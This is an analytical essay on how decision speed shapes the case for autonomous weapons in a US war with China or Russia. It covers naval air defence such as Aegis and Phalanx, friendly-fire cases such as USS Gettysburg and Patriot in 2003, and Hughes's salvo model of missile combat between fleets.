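# Speed in a war between the United States and China or Russia, and its effect on the adoption of autonomous weapons

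## What speed means in war, and why planners expect it to matter against China and Russia

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a person. Navies have used such weapons for decades in a narrow role, shooting down incoming missiles. Military planners are now considering giving machines much more of the work of finding and attacking targets, and speed is one of their main reasons. They expect a war between the United States and China or Russia to favour the side that detects, decides and fires sooner, and they doubt that people can keep up. *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (Annett, 2026), an essay from the US National Defense University, makes the general claim that the pace of fighting across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace "exceeds the limits of unaided human cognition". Annett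 offers no timings to support this, and whether people can keep up may well differ between a ship under missile attack and a headquarters planning next week's air raids.

The usual definition of an autonomous weapon follows the U.S. Department of Defense directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It depends on who picks the target, however simple or advanced the machine. A missile that steers itself to a ship is only semi-autonomous if an officer picked that ship or a particular flotilla. If the officer picks only a type of target, such as one model of tank, and leaves the missile to find an example, the weapon is autonomous. Russia's V2U attack drone is probably the closest current example. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the V2U as fully autonomous, but also says that nobody has yet fielded a drone that does the whole job alone, from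 planning the route to choosing how to strike.

Under American policy, lack of time is already a reason to let a machine fire under human supervision. In supervised autonomy, the machine selects and attacks targets while a person watches and can stop it. The Phalanx, a radar-directed gun on American warships, works this way in its automatic mode. The Pentagon counts supervised weapons as autonomous, but exempts them from its special senior review when they defend crewed ships or occupied bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks".

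A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or proposes targets and plans but leaves the decision to attack to a person. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence for targeting, is an example. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for its errors, can reduce the person's role in practice without any formal change. CSIS wants the Pentagon to count targeting software as an autonomous weapon in its own right once it can choose targets and direct drones onto them without an operator.

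American policy also does not require a person to approve each shot, contrary to a common belief (Horowitz, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2025). It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), that phrase covers broad decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control.

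### Where an attack loses time

The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it and checking the result. American forces count six: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. War on the Rocks traces the scheme to the late 1990s and to General John Jumper, later the Air Force's chief of staff. Guided bombs had made stationary targets in the open easy to destroy, so opponents began hiding or moving. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Compressing the Kill Chain* cites Serb tanks under trees and Taliban fighters in caves. A target that appears only briefly is safe if it disappears before the chain is complete.

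Suppose the target is a truck that carries a missile launcher. To find it, a satellite, aircraft or listening post must pick up some trace of it. That can take time because a sensor has to look at the right place, and then an analyst or a program has to notice the truck in the picture. Fixing the truck means working out its exact position, often with a second sensor that is in use elsewhere. Tracking it means holding contact as it drives, and a tunnel or a bank of cloud can force the search to start again.

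The target step usually involves the most people. According to the summary of the American joint targeting manual in O'Reilly's *The Cyber Kill Chain®*, this step includes choosing a weapon, assessing the risk and planning the attack. Staff may also have to clear the airspace and reach a commander with the authority to approve the strike. In the engage step, the force sends the order and the weapon flies to the target. Somebody then has to assess the result by looking at the target again with a sensor. Without this check, the force may waste a second missile on a wreck or leave a working launcher alone.

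Much of the delay comes from the handovers between these steps. "First we collect, then we analyze, then we report," Jumper complained in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *From Sensor to Shooter*. He wanted to get from a sensor's first sighting to a shooter's lock on the target in ten minutes or less by having aircraft and spacecraft pass data directly to each other. In Afghanistan, Predator drones were already streaming live video to AC-130 gunships. This saved time without any machine choosing a target, so a shorter kill chain is not in itself evidence of autonomy.

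### Four kinds of speed

Speed in war can mean at least four things. Weapon speed is how fast a missile, aircraft or drone travels. Decision speed is how quickly a force goes from detecting something to ordering or refusing an attack. Tempo is how many targets a force can attack in a given time. Adaptation speed is how quickly a force changes its weapons, software and tactics.

An attacker may need both a faster decision and a faster missile to hit a mobile target, as an invented example shows. A launcher truck stops for 30 minutes at a spot 600 kilometres away. The attacker's staff takes 60 minutes to decide, and its cruise missile, flying at 900 kilometres an hour, takes another 40 to arrive, for a total of 100 minutes. A missile that flies at 6,000 kilometres an hour, roughly five times the speed of sound, would cut the flight to 6 minutes, but the total would still be 66. If the attacker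 instead kept the old missile and cut the staff's time to 10 minutes, the total would be 50, which is also too long. With both changes the total falls to 16 minutes, and the attacker can hit the truck before it leaves.

If ten trucks stop at once, the staff handles one target at a time, at 10 minutes each. It hits the first truck after 16 minutes and the second after 26, and the other eight drive off. Decision speed is excellent, but tempo is poor. More staff could raise the tempo, as could software that prepares ten cases at once. If the enemy then parks inflatable decoys among the trucks, the attacker destroys decoys at the same rate until someone notices, retrains the recognition software and gets the new version to the units.

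That last delay can run to weeks or years, and armed forces treat it as a separate problem. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, 2026, with the stated aim of fixing a buying system that lags behind technology (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). Fixing that system would speed up adaptation but not decisions in battle.

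### Boyd's loop

Much of the military talk about speed goes back to John Boyd, an American fighter pilot. Boyd set out to explain why American F-86s did better against Soviet-made MiG-15s in the Korean War, even though the MiG-15 could fly faster and higher and turn better, according to Task & Purpose's *Why The OODA Loop Is Forever*. He came to describe combat as a contest in which each side repeats a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, called the "OODA loop". Orienting means making sense of what one sees, drawing on training, experience and habit.

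Boyd (2018), *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, a set of slides, advises operating "at a faster tempo or rhythm than our adversaries" or, better yet, getting inside their loop. The reason given is that an opponent whose picture of events keeps falling out of date becomes confused and reacts too much or too little. This advice gives some basis to the common reading of the loop as a race that the faster side wins, but Grant Hammond, who edited the slides, adds that rapidity for Boyd included knowing when to slow down. Tremblay, a Marine Corps major, complains in the thesis *Shaping and Adapting* that the simplified version has led to a growing emphasis on absolute speed at the expense of relative speed and effectiveness.

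Chuck Spinney, one of Boyd's close associates, illustrates the difference with the Normandy landings of 1944. The Allies spent months persuading the German command that the invasion would come at the Pas-de-Calais, and decoded German messages to check whether the deception was working. German units in the field reacted faster than Allied ones, but this helped them little at first because the high command held back its armoured reserves for a landing at the Pas-de-Calais that never came. Spinney concludes in *Speed versus Quickness* that the Allies had the "quicker" loop although the Germans had the speedier one.

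This definition of "quick" is so broad that it could describe almost any winner. The example still matters for automation, because software working from a false picture will send weapons to the wrong place sooner. Raw speed can still help a side correct a mistake once someone has noticed it. Spinney acknowledges that fast-reacting German ground forces recovered well enough to get many troops out before the Allies closed the trap at Falaise.

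### The two wars planners have in mind

One scenario is a fight over Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims, roughly 160 kilometres off the Chinese coast. American forces would have to come from bases in Japan, from Guam, some 2,700 kilometres away, or from ships at sea, and Chinese missiles can reach all of these. Guam is within range of the DF-26 ballistic missile, which can fly about 4,000 kilometres. China could therefore fire from its own territory in salvos, groups of missiles timed to arrive at nearly the same moment, while American ships and aircraft operated far from their stores of ammunition. Both sides would search the same waters with satellites, radars, aircraft and submarines, and both would try to jam the radio links and satellite navigation that weapons depend on. Once a missile came over the horizon, the defenders would have very little time to stop it.

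The other is a fight between Russia and NATO on the alliance's eastern flank, which runs from Finland and the Baltic states down through Poland to the Black Sea. Here the distances are short for both sides. The land link between Poland and Lithuania is about 65 kilometres wide, with the Russian territory of Kaliningrad on one side and Russia's ally Belarus on the other. Vilnius, the Lithuanian capital, is about 30 kilometres from Belarus. Rockets, drones and short-range ballistic missiles could reach troops, airfields and rail junctions from the first hour.

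The war in Ukraine gives some idea of how densely drones might be used. CSIS estimates that drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. CSIS also counts about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones, or about 170 a day, and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles in Russia's air campaign against Ukrainian cities in October 2025. Jamming is constant, and a drone that depends on an operator may crash or drift off course when it loses its link.

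A war with China, fought mainly at sea, would pose different problems from a land war with Russia. Warships are few, large and valuable, and the open sea offers little cover, so the main difficulties are finding them and surviving the counterattack. Targets on land are numerous and cheap, and they sit among civilians and friendly troops. Programming a machine to fire at anything approaching a destroyer at three times the speed of sound, where it can do so safely, is much easier than programming one to tell a military supply truck from a civilian van.

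### The argument for handing decisions to machines

Planners and analysts seldom set the argument out in full. Assembled from its parts, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. *Contact is brief.* A target shows itself, or a threat arrives, for less time than people need to decide. Warship defence is the purest test, with only seconds to spare. A missile exchange between fleets tests the premise over hundreds of kilometres, where finding the enemy may take longer than shooting. AI pilots test it in air combat, and nuclear warning tests it where an error would cost most.
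2. *Targets outnumber staff.* In Ukraine, CSIS reports, a strike by one small drone with a video link to its pilot takes three to six people. A force that wants to use many thousands of drones at once cannot crew them at that rate. Maven and the Air Force's planning experiments test the premise for headquarters, and the American drone programmes for a war over Taiwan test it for operators.
3. *Links fail.* A weapon that has lost contact must either act alone or give up. The Congressional Research Service gives operations where communications are poor or absent as the expected military use of autonomous weapons. The war between Russia and Ukraine is the test.
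4. *The opponent will automate.* American officials have stated that the United States may be compelled to build autonomous weapons if its competitors do. China's plans for AI-driven war are the main test of whether the competitor is in fact doing so.
5. *So people must step back* from individual decisions to attack, and either supervise the machines or set their orders in advance. The danger that machine speed could start or widen a war bears on this conclusion directly, because handing over decisions might leave both sides worse off even if every premise were true.

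Only the first premise is about decision speed. The second is about tempo, and a decision-support system may be enough to keep up with it. The third has little to do with speed, because even a slow drone in a slow war would need some autonomy if the enemy had cut its link. The Mitchell Institute's *Critical Attributes that Create a Kill Chain Advantage* (2023) recommends another answer to a broken link, a "kill web" in which many sensors and shooters can work with one another, so that an attack can take a different path when the enemy destroys part of the network.

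The fourth premise can be self-fulfilling, since each side may justify its programme by citing the other's. CSIS makes a sharper version of the argument, that Russia learns from every engagement in Ukraine and the United States "cannot match that learning rate by deliberating". This too concerns adaptation speed, and CSIS proposes experimenting in American training and exercises to address it.

The conclusion also assumes that the machine chooses well enough, a premise its supporters tend to leave unstated. The Pentagon's directive requires tests against "adaptive adversaries", opponents who change their behaviour to defeat the weapon. Such tests are hard to run convincingly in peacetime, when the real adversary has good reason to hide its tactics.

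### Stability

First-strike advantage is how much better off a side is if it attacks first than if it is attacked first. When the advantage is large, each government in a crisis has to worry about what it would lose by waiting, and about whether the other government has the same worry. Crisis stability means that neither side feels pressed to attack first. It depends on what each side stands to lose by waiting, so a fast weapon doesn't necessarily reduce it. A faster strike missile that can destroy aircraft on their runways makes waiting more dangerous, but a faster interceptor may make it safer by letting a fleet survive the first salvo.

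Strategic stability is crisis stability between nuclear-armed states. It depends mainly on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after being attacked. A country whose missile submarines would survive a first strike has time to check whether a warning of attack is real before responding. The United States, China and Russia all have nuclear weapons, so a war over Taiwan or the Baltic states would put strategic stability at risk even if it began with drones and conventional missiles.

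## Defending a warship when a missile is seconds away

A missile that skims the waves stays hidden behind the curve of the Earth until it is about 25 kilometres from its target. It can then reach the ship in 30 to 90 seconds. Navies have let machines fire in this situation for long enough that there is a record to judge them by, including several occasions when American crews shot at the wrong aircraft.

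### How Aegis and Phalanx work

Aegis, the combat system of American cruisers and destroyers, links the ship's radar, computers and missiles. In CSIS's *Maritime Security Dialogue*, Rear Admiral Tom Druggan traces it to the fear that many anti-ship missiles would arrive almost at once. Live-fire failures in the 1960s had shown that the Navy's older weapons could not handle such an attack. Decision speed and tempo therefore both drove the adoption of Aegis.

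The radar searches the sky and keeps a running record, called a track, of each object's position, course and speed. It can follow more than 100 objects at a time, according to the U.S. Navy's fact sheet *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). A sailor or the computer then labels each track as friendly, unknown or hostile. The evidence includes the object's speed, location, radio and radar emissions, and response to identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which the ship sends a coded radio question and a friendly aircraft's transponder answers it. A correct answer is good evidence of a friend, but silence can mean either an enemy or broken equipment. If the crew decides to fire, operators pick the weapon and the computer calculates when to launch and where to intercept (Watermolen, *The shield of the fleet*, 2025).

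*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how the crew's share of this work depends on the mode. The crew can identify every track by hand, or enter rules in advance (the Navy calls them "doctrine") that Aegis follows to send IFF queries and label the tracks itself. In Auto SM mode, Aegis also picks out the threatening tracks and alerts the crew, who must still order the shot, which makes it a decision-support system. In Auto-Special, a form of supervised autonomy, Aegis fires at anything that meets the preset rules unless someone halts the engagement.

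Phalanx, the radar-directed gun, is the last layer of defense. It searches for targets, tracks them, fires and checks the results by itself, according to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021). It fires 4,500 rounds a minute from a magazine of 1,550, enough for about 21 seconds. Its effective range is only about 1.5 kilometres, according to *Phalanx CIWS*, a Fandom wiki article. A missile just below the speed of sound crosses that distance in five seconds, and one at three times that speed in less than two. The current version has a control station where operators can look at a target before firing, according to *Last line of defense*, a page by the gun's maker, RTX. This is useful against a helicopter or a speedboat, but nobody can inspect a missile in two seconds, so the crew effectively makes its decision earlier, when it switches on the automatic mode.

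### The time budget

The distance at which a ship's radar can first see a low missile is roughly

distance in km = 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height),

with both heights in metres. The constant allows for the atmosphere, which bends radar waves slightly around the Earth. For a radar 16 metres above the water and a missile flying at 4 metres, the square roots are 4 and 2, so the distance is 4.12 × 6, or about 25 kilometres. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers that in 82 seconds. At 900 metres a second it needs 27.

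The crew can't spend all of this time deciding. Suppose the radar takes 5 seconds to form a steady track, the crew takes another 15 to identify it and order a shot, and the interceptor averages 900 metres a second. Suppose also that in automatic mode the computer takes 3 seconds instead of the crew's 15. These are round numbers for illustration, not Navy data.

| Missile speed | Who decides | Delay before launch | Missile's distance at launch | Distance at interception | Time left if the interceptor misses |
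|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | Crew | 20 s | 18.7 km | 14.0 km | 47 s |
| 300 m/s | Machine | 8 s | 22.3 km | 16.7 km | 56 s |
| 900 m/s | Crew | 20 s | 6.7 km | 3.4 km | 4 s |
| 900 m/s | Machine | 8 s | 17.5 km | 8.8 km | 10 s |

Against the slower missile, the crew has time to think. If the first interceptor misses, they have time for at least two more, and letting the machine decide saves only nine seconds. Against the faster missile, they have time for only one shot, and if it misses, they have little left to try except Phalanx. Letting the machine decide saves 12 seconds, which gives them time for a second shot.

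In a real engagement, the interceptor has to leave its launcher, turn and gather speed, which takes longer than a constant average speed suggests. Weather and sea conditions also change what the radar can detect. CIMSEC, a naval affairs site, charts the range at which Aegis radars began tracking their targets in 20 live-fire exercises under differing conditions.

A fleet can also get more warning by putting a radar in the air. By the same formula, an aircraft at 7,500 metres has a horizon of about 365 kilometres against the same missile, which gives 20 minutes' warning at 300 metres a second. American carriers fly a radar plane, the E-2D Hawkeye, for this purpose. If the plane is in the right place and its radar can distinguish the missile from the waves, the ship's crew may have minutes to identify a slow missile, and there is much less reason to fire automatically.

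### The Red Sea

The Houthis, who control much of northern Yemen, gave these defences their longest test in combat, beginning in October 2023. On October 19, the destroyer USS Carney shot down four cruise missiles and 15 drones over about ten hours. They were apparently aimed at Israel, not the ship. The strain on Carney's crew came more from the number of targets and the length of the engagement than from having only seconds to react.

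The crew of USS Gravely had far less time on January 30, 2024. American officials told CNN that a Houthi cruise missile came within about a mile of the destroyer before the ship's Phalanx gun shot it down. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers a mile in a little over five seconds, so the crew could have done little at that range beyond letting the gun fire. The Navy has not published a full account of how the missile got so close.

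The Houthis had tried to attack Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times by December 2024, according to a later Navy investigation cited by Marine Corps Times, and no missile had hit an American warship. This is a good record for the ships, aircraft and crews as a whole, but it is weaker evidence for automatic fire, because the public rarely learns which mode a ship was using. The Houthis also fired far fewer missiles at a time than China could.

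### USS Gettysburg, December 22, 2024

The cruiser USS Gettysburg ran air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts. In the early hours of December 22, 2024, local time, it fired at two of the carrier's own F/A-18 Super Hornets and shot one down. The Navy released its investigation a year later.

Well before that night, a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). Gettysburg had spent only seven days with the strike group in the 45 days before the shooting. The cruiser took no part in planning the carrier's December 21 air strikes on Yemen, and its watch team did not understand when or how the jets would return.

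Soon after the strikes began, Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, went down for about three hours. The Houthis struck back sooner than expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to air defence. The cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that the reassignment surprised him and that he called his superiors to voice concern. An American official told TWZ that the strike group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones (*F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*).

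As the jets came back to land, the crew was changing shifts in the cruiser's combat information center, where sailors track and fight the air battle. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land. The Hawkeye overhead had a radar fault, and Gettysburg's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had been failing on and off for weeks. The sailors on duty did not know this, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. They also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. When two Super Hornets appeared on their screens as "unknown", they took them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

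The cruiser Gettysburg fired two SM-2 missiles at friendly jets within about a minute. The crew of the first jet, a tanker coming in to land, watched the launch and at first assumed the missile was for a drone. Then it turned towards them, and they ejected before it hit. The second jet had just refuelled from that tanker. Its pilot lit the afterburners, kept a hand on the ejection handle and decided to wait one more second. The missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet. The cruiser also tracked a third friendly jet but did not fire at it.

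Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, and a military lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed a friendly marking on what was supposed to be an enemy missile. Yet for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire, hold fire or break off, Marine Corps Times reports. In American air defence, "hold fire" also means destroying interceptors already in flight, if possible. No order could have come fast enough to make the first shot safe, but investigators found that the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stopped the second.

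They placed most of the blame on Hodges, whose decision to fire they called "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also faulted sailors throughout the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that people who could have challenged the decision did not. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, admitted that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the group.

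The Navy then discovered that the IFF fault affected ships across its surface fleet, not only Gettysburg. By December 2025 it had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis and had started 15 training initiatives. Hodges left the command in January 2025. The Navy has refused to say whom it punished or how.

### Was there too little time, or too little information?

Time pressure explains part of what happened. In earlier attacks, Houthi fire had left sailors only seconds to decide, Fortune (2024) noted on the day of the shooting. If the tracks really had been cruise missiles, the ship might have been lost while the crew waited for certainty. A 1991 Navy training manual quoted by Kahn and colleagues covers almost this situation. If time is short and no correct IFF reply arrives, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". Gettysburg's crew may or may not have learned that exact rule,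 but it shows how a missing IFF reply and too little time can lead a crew to target a friendly aircraft.

But the investigation does not support time pressure as the main cause. It found that sailors across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. The missing exercise days, neglected IFF fault and poorly shared flight plan all dated from hours or weeks before the launch. The crew had only seconds to decide largely because it had already lost track of its own aircraft.

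Whether more automation would have helped Gettysburg depends on the firing rules chosen by its crew, who misunderstood the situation that night. The ship already had the latest version of Aegis, according to the American Homefront Project (2025), a public radio programme on military life. In Auto-Special, the computer would have worked from the same degraded radar picture and the same missing IFF replies. It might have shot at all three jets, and sooner, if the rules were loose, or at none of them if the rules were strict, for example if they set a minimum speed well above that of an aircraft coming in to land.

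Automation that alerts the crew, rather than firing weapons, looks more promising. Software could have warned the new shift that the IFF was unreliable, or flagged that a supposed missile on Gettysburg's screens was marked as friendly on the carrier's. But this software might not work reliably. *Aegis Modernization Program*, a report from the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E), described continuing concerns in fiscal year 2024 about the stability of Aegis display software and the reliability of the radar hardware.

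### Vincennes and Patriot

On July 3, 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when it mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The decision to fire came about four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, recounts that altitude readings from the ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, while the crew reported that it was descending. The display didn't indicate whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so sailors had to compare successive readings in their heads or on scratch pads. An engineer with combat experience had fought for such an indicator in the 1970s. Aegis may also have automatically given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a Navy plane landing far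 away, in which case anyone who asked about the old number would have heard the wrong aircraft's altitude.

The Vincennes crew had good data and misread it, whereas the data on Gettysburg was bad. A machine that took altitude into account might have prevented the attack on the airliner, so the Vincennes case partly supports automation, but it also supports better screens, which would have been cheaper.

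The Army's Patriot batteries, which defend against aircraft and ballistic missiles on land, have much the same range of modes as Aegis, but Army guidance made automatic engagement the default, while the Navy trained its crews to prefer human judgment. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, one battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its two crew, and another shot down a Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. A third locked its radar onto an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. These were three of Patriot's 12 engagements in the war.

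The battery that hit the Tornado had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and fired in self-defence, according to The Cove, an Australian Army site. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. IFF had also performed badly in training exercises, but nobody had properly fixed it. Kahn and colleagues note that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the wrong target. Being able to veto a shot did little good when the operator had no independent reason to doubt what the screen showed.

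An error rate that looks excellent in a test can be disastrous when nearly everything in the air is friendly. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites nine ballistic missile attacks in the first 30 days of the Iraq war that Patriot might have had to counter, compared with 41,000 aircraft sorties. If a system recognised every missile but mistook one sortie in a thousand for a threat, it would raise nine true alarms and 41 false ones, so more than four in five would be false.

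A software fault can also stop a machine from firing when it should. In 1991 a timing error in Patriot's computer let a Scud missile through to a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, where it killed 28 American soldiers. Specialists already had a patch, but installing it had not been a priority, so it came too late to save the soldiers.

Human pilots also misidentify aircraft. Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait in March 2026, and EurAsian Times cites reports that a Kuwaiti fighter jet shot them down. In December 2026 the US military attributed the loss of an F-16 to "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft (Phillips, 2026, *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft*).

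### How narrow the task really is

Supporters of machine decisions regard ship defence as their strongest case because the task is narrow. The weapon has to recognise a fast object heading for the ship, usually over open water, and it is meant to destroy a missile, not people. Holding fire can also be fatal. In 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors while the ship's Phalanx gun was in standby mode. An obvious objection is that the main difficulty is identifying the object, and that the machine or its crew fails at this step, before the weapon fires.

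The reply holds for Gettysburg and Patriot, but it applies less to the fastest missiles. No airliner, and hardly any friendly jet, flies straight at a destroyer at 900 metres a second, a few metres above the waves, so the missiles that leave a crew the least time are among the easiest to recognise. A subsonic missile is easier to confuse with an aircraft, but it gives the crew about three times as long to check. Against single missiles, a navy can therefore let the machine fire at very fast, very low targets and have people decide whether to fire at the rest.

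A large salvo upsets this division of labour. If 20 subsonic missiles cross the horizon together, the crew has about four seconds for each, though it would have had ample time to deal with one alone. Some of the tracks may also be friendly jets returning. Automatic fire is most useful in this situation, but also most dangerous unless the fleet has kept its own aircraft out of the lanes where the system can fire automatically.

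These weapons fire only at what seems to be attacking, so they do not in themselves give either side a reason to strike first, although commanders who trust their fleet's defenses may feel freer to attack. The weapons also depend on information about where friendly aircraft are. On the USS Gettysburg, IFF and Link 16, which help provide that information, broke down without any enemy interference, and China would try to jam both in a war over Taiwan.

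## A missile exchange between fleets near Taiwan

Two fleets that find each other in the waters around Taiwan could each fire dozens of missiles from hundreds of kilometres away. Crews have only seconds to react once those missiles come over the horizon. Well before that, their commanders face the harder decisions of whether to trust a sighting and how many missiles to fire at it, knowing that the enemy may be about to fire too. Wayne Hughes, a retired American navy captain who taught at the Naval Postgraduate School, built a simple model of such a battle. It has become a standard way to understand combat with cruise missiles, according to Wills (2022).

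### The salvo model

Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, treats the battle as an exchange of salvos. Each salvo costs the fleet on the receiving end

ships lost = (missiles on target − missiles stopped) ÷ hits needed to disable a ship.

In Hughes's notation, fleet A has A ships that each fire α accurate missiles. Fleet B has B ships that each stop b₃ missiles and stay in action until they have taken b₁ hits. Fleet B therefore loses (αA − b₃B) ÷ b₁ ships, meaning that they can no longer fight. Sinking a ship would take two to four times as much ordnance as disabling it, but the attacker's first concern is to stop it firing back.

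Suppose each side has 10 ships. Each ship fires 4 accurate missiles, can stop 3 incoming ones, and is out of action after 2 hits. If both fleets fire at the same time, each faces 40 missiles. Each fleet stops 30, and the other 10 disable 5 of its ships, leaving it at half strength.

If one fleet's missiles land before the other has launched, they again disable five ships, but this time only five are left to fire back. Those five fire 20 missiles at a fleet that can stop 30, so none gets through. A second salvo of 40 missiles would then disable the remaining five ships, which can stop only 15. The fleet that struck first would therefore defeat an equal fleet without losing a ship.

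Hughes's rule for commanders is to attack effectively first. Being effective matters as much as being first, because a salvo that is too small or aimed at the wrong area wastes missiles and may reveal where they were launched.

Firing first mattered less when fleets fought with guns than it did once they had aircraft carriers. Naval thinkers of the early twentieth century assumed that one round of gunfire would destroy about a tenth of the enemy's strength, which left the enemy plenty of time to fire back. Hughes finds that in 1942 one carrier's aircraft could, on average, disable one enemy carrier in a single strike. At that rate, if three carriers met two and struck first, they would disable both and lose none. If the two struck first, they would disable two of the three and outnumber the remaining carrier two to one. A missile-armed warship may be able to disable several ships like itself,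 which makes firing first even more valuable.

Thomas Beall, a Navy lieutenant, tested the model and its gunfire equivalent on 14 battles of the two world wars and found that they reproduced the results reasonably well. But he had to enter what had really happened, including who fired when and how often they hit. Hughes concedes that nobody knows these things beforehand, so the model cannot forecast who would win off Taiwan, though it is useful for working out which advantages matter most.

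### Automated defence and automated attack

Software can change either side of the subtraction. Automated defence, such as Aegis in its automatic mode, may let each ship stop more missiles in the short time available. Automated attack would combine sightings, assign a target to each missile and launch sooner. That could put more missiles on target, or get them there before the enemy fires. Small changes make a large difference in the ten-ship example, with 2 hits still disabling a ship:

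| Accurate missiles fired per ship | Missiles stopped per ship | Ships lost by the fleet struck first | Ships lost by the fleet that fired first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 0 |

If each ship can stop one more missile, the first-strike advantage disappears, and a commander can wait to check a doubtful sighting. If each ship instead fires one more accurate missile, the first salvo disables the whole enemy fleet, and waiting becomes very dangerous. Automated defence therefore increases stability, while automated attack reduces it. If both fleets add both, the effects cancel out, and five ships are at stake, as before.

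The result in the second row depends on the assumption that ships stop every missile until the salvo overwhelms them, but real defences let some missiles through. *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023), the report on a set of CSIS wargames about Taiwan, assumed that one interceptor has a 70 percent chance of stopping a missile, so two have a 91 percent chance. At that rate, three or four of the 40 missiles would still hit, enough to disable one or two ships.

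Past combat suggests that even this is optimistic. The same report cites B. R. Prakash's count of cruise missile attacks on warships since 1967. Of the 124 missiles fired at ships that were alert and defending themselves, 34 hit, or 27 percent. At that rate, the 40 missiles would disable about five ships, as many as in the original example. The rate may be too high for a modern destroyer, since many of those attacks involved older ships, but it is a reason to doubt that better software alone would remove the first-strike advantage.

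Automation also cannot supply more interceptors. Firing two at each of 40 incoming missiles uses 80, and the enemy may have another salvo ready. The Heritage Foundation's *Assessing the U.S. Indo-Pacific Munitions System* lists limited stocks and the slow reloading of warships among the main American weaknesses in the region.

A navy can reduce the first-strike advantage without automation by building tougher ships or more of them. If a ship in the example could take four hits instead of two, the first salvo would disable only two or three ships. Adding ships helps even more reliably. Hughes (1995), in *A salvo model of warships in missile combat*, calculates that a fleet with twice as many ships can match an enemy whose ships are each twice as good at attacking, defending and absorbing hits.

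### What a faster decision adds

In a fuller version of the model, Hughes multiplies each fleet's missiles by a number between 0 and 1 for its scouting, or how well it finds and tracks the enemy. A similar number reduces the defence of a fleet that is not alert. If poor scouting sends a quarter of the 40 missiles to the wrong place, only 30 arrive and the defenders can stop them all. If the defenders are surprised and each ship stops 2 missiles instead of 3, the 40 missiles disable all ten ships.

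Decision speed affects scouting because ships move. At 30 knots, a ship covers about 18.5 kilometres in 20 minutes. Suppose a satellite sees a ship once, 500 kilometres from the launcher, and the ship then sails in a straight line at up to 30 knots in a direction the attacker doesn't know. The missile flies straight to where the ship was seen and receives no updates on the way. When the missile arrives, the ship could be anywhere in a circle around that point, with a radius equal to the ship's maximum speed multiplied by the time since the sighting.

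| Missile speed | Time to decide | Time from sighting to arrival | Farthest the ship can have gone | Area to search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270 m/s | 20 min | 51 min | 47 km | 7,000 km² |
| 270 m/s | 1 min | 32 min | 30 km | 2,700 km² |
| 1,700 m/s | 20 min | 25 min | 23 km | 1,700 km² |
| 1,700 m/s | 1 min | 6 min | 5.5 km | 94 km² |

Cutting the decision time from 20 minutes to one shrinks the search area about 2.5-fold with the slower missile, which flies a little below the speed of sound, and about 18-fold with the faster one, which flies at about five times the speed of sound. As with the launcher truck that stopped for 30 minutes, a faster decision helps much more when the missile is also fast.

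The search area also affects how much autonomy the missile needs. A circle of 7,000 square kilometres near Taiwan could contain merchant ships, fishing boats and several warships, so the missile's sensor and software would have to pick out the right one. A circle of 94 square kilometres may contain no ships other than the target. Faster decisions at headquarters can therefore reduce the need for autonomy in the weapon.

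Better information can also shrink the area a missile has to search. If an aircraft keeps watching the target and sends the ship's position to the missile in flight, the 20 minutes hardly matter, at least until the enemy shoots down the aircraft or jams the link. If the sighting is already an hour old when it reaches the staff, the quick decision would shrink the slower missile's search area by only about a third.

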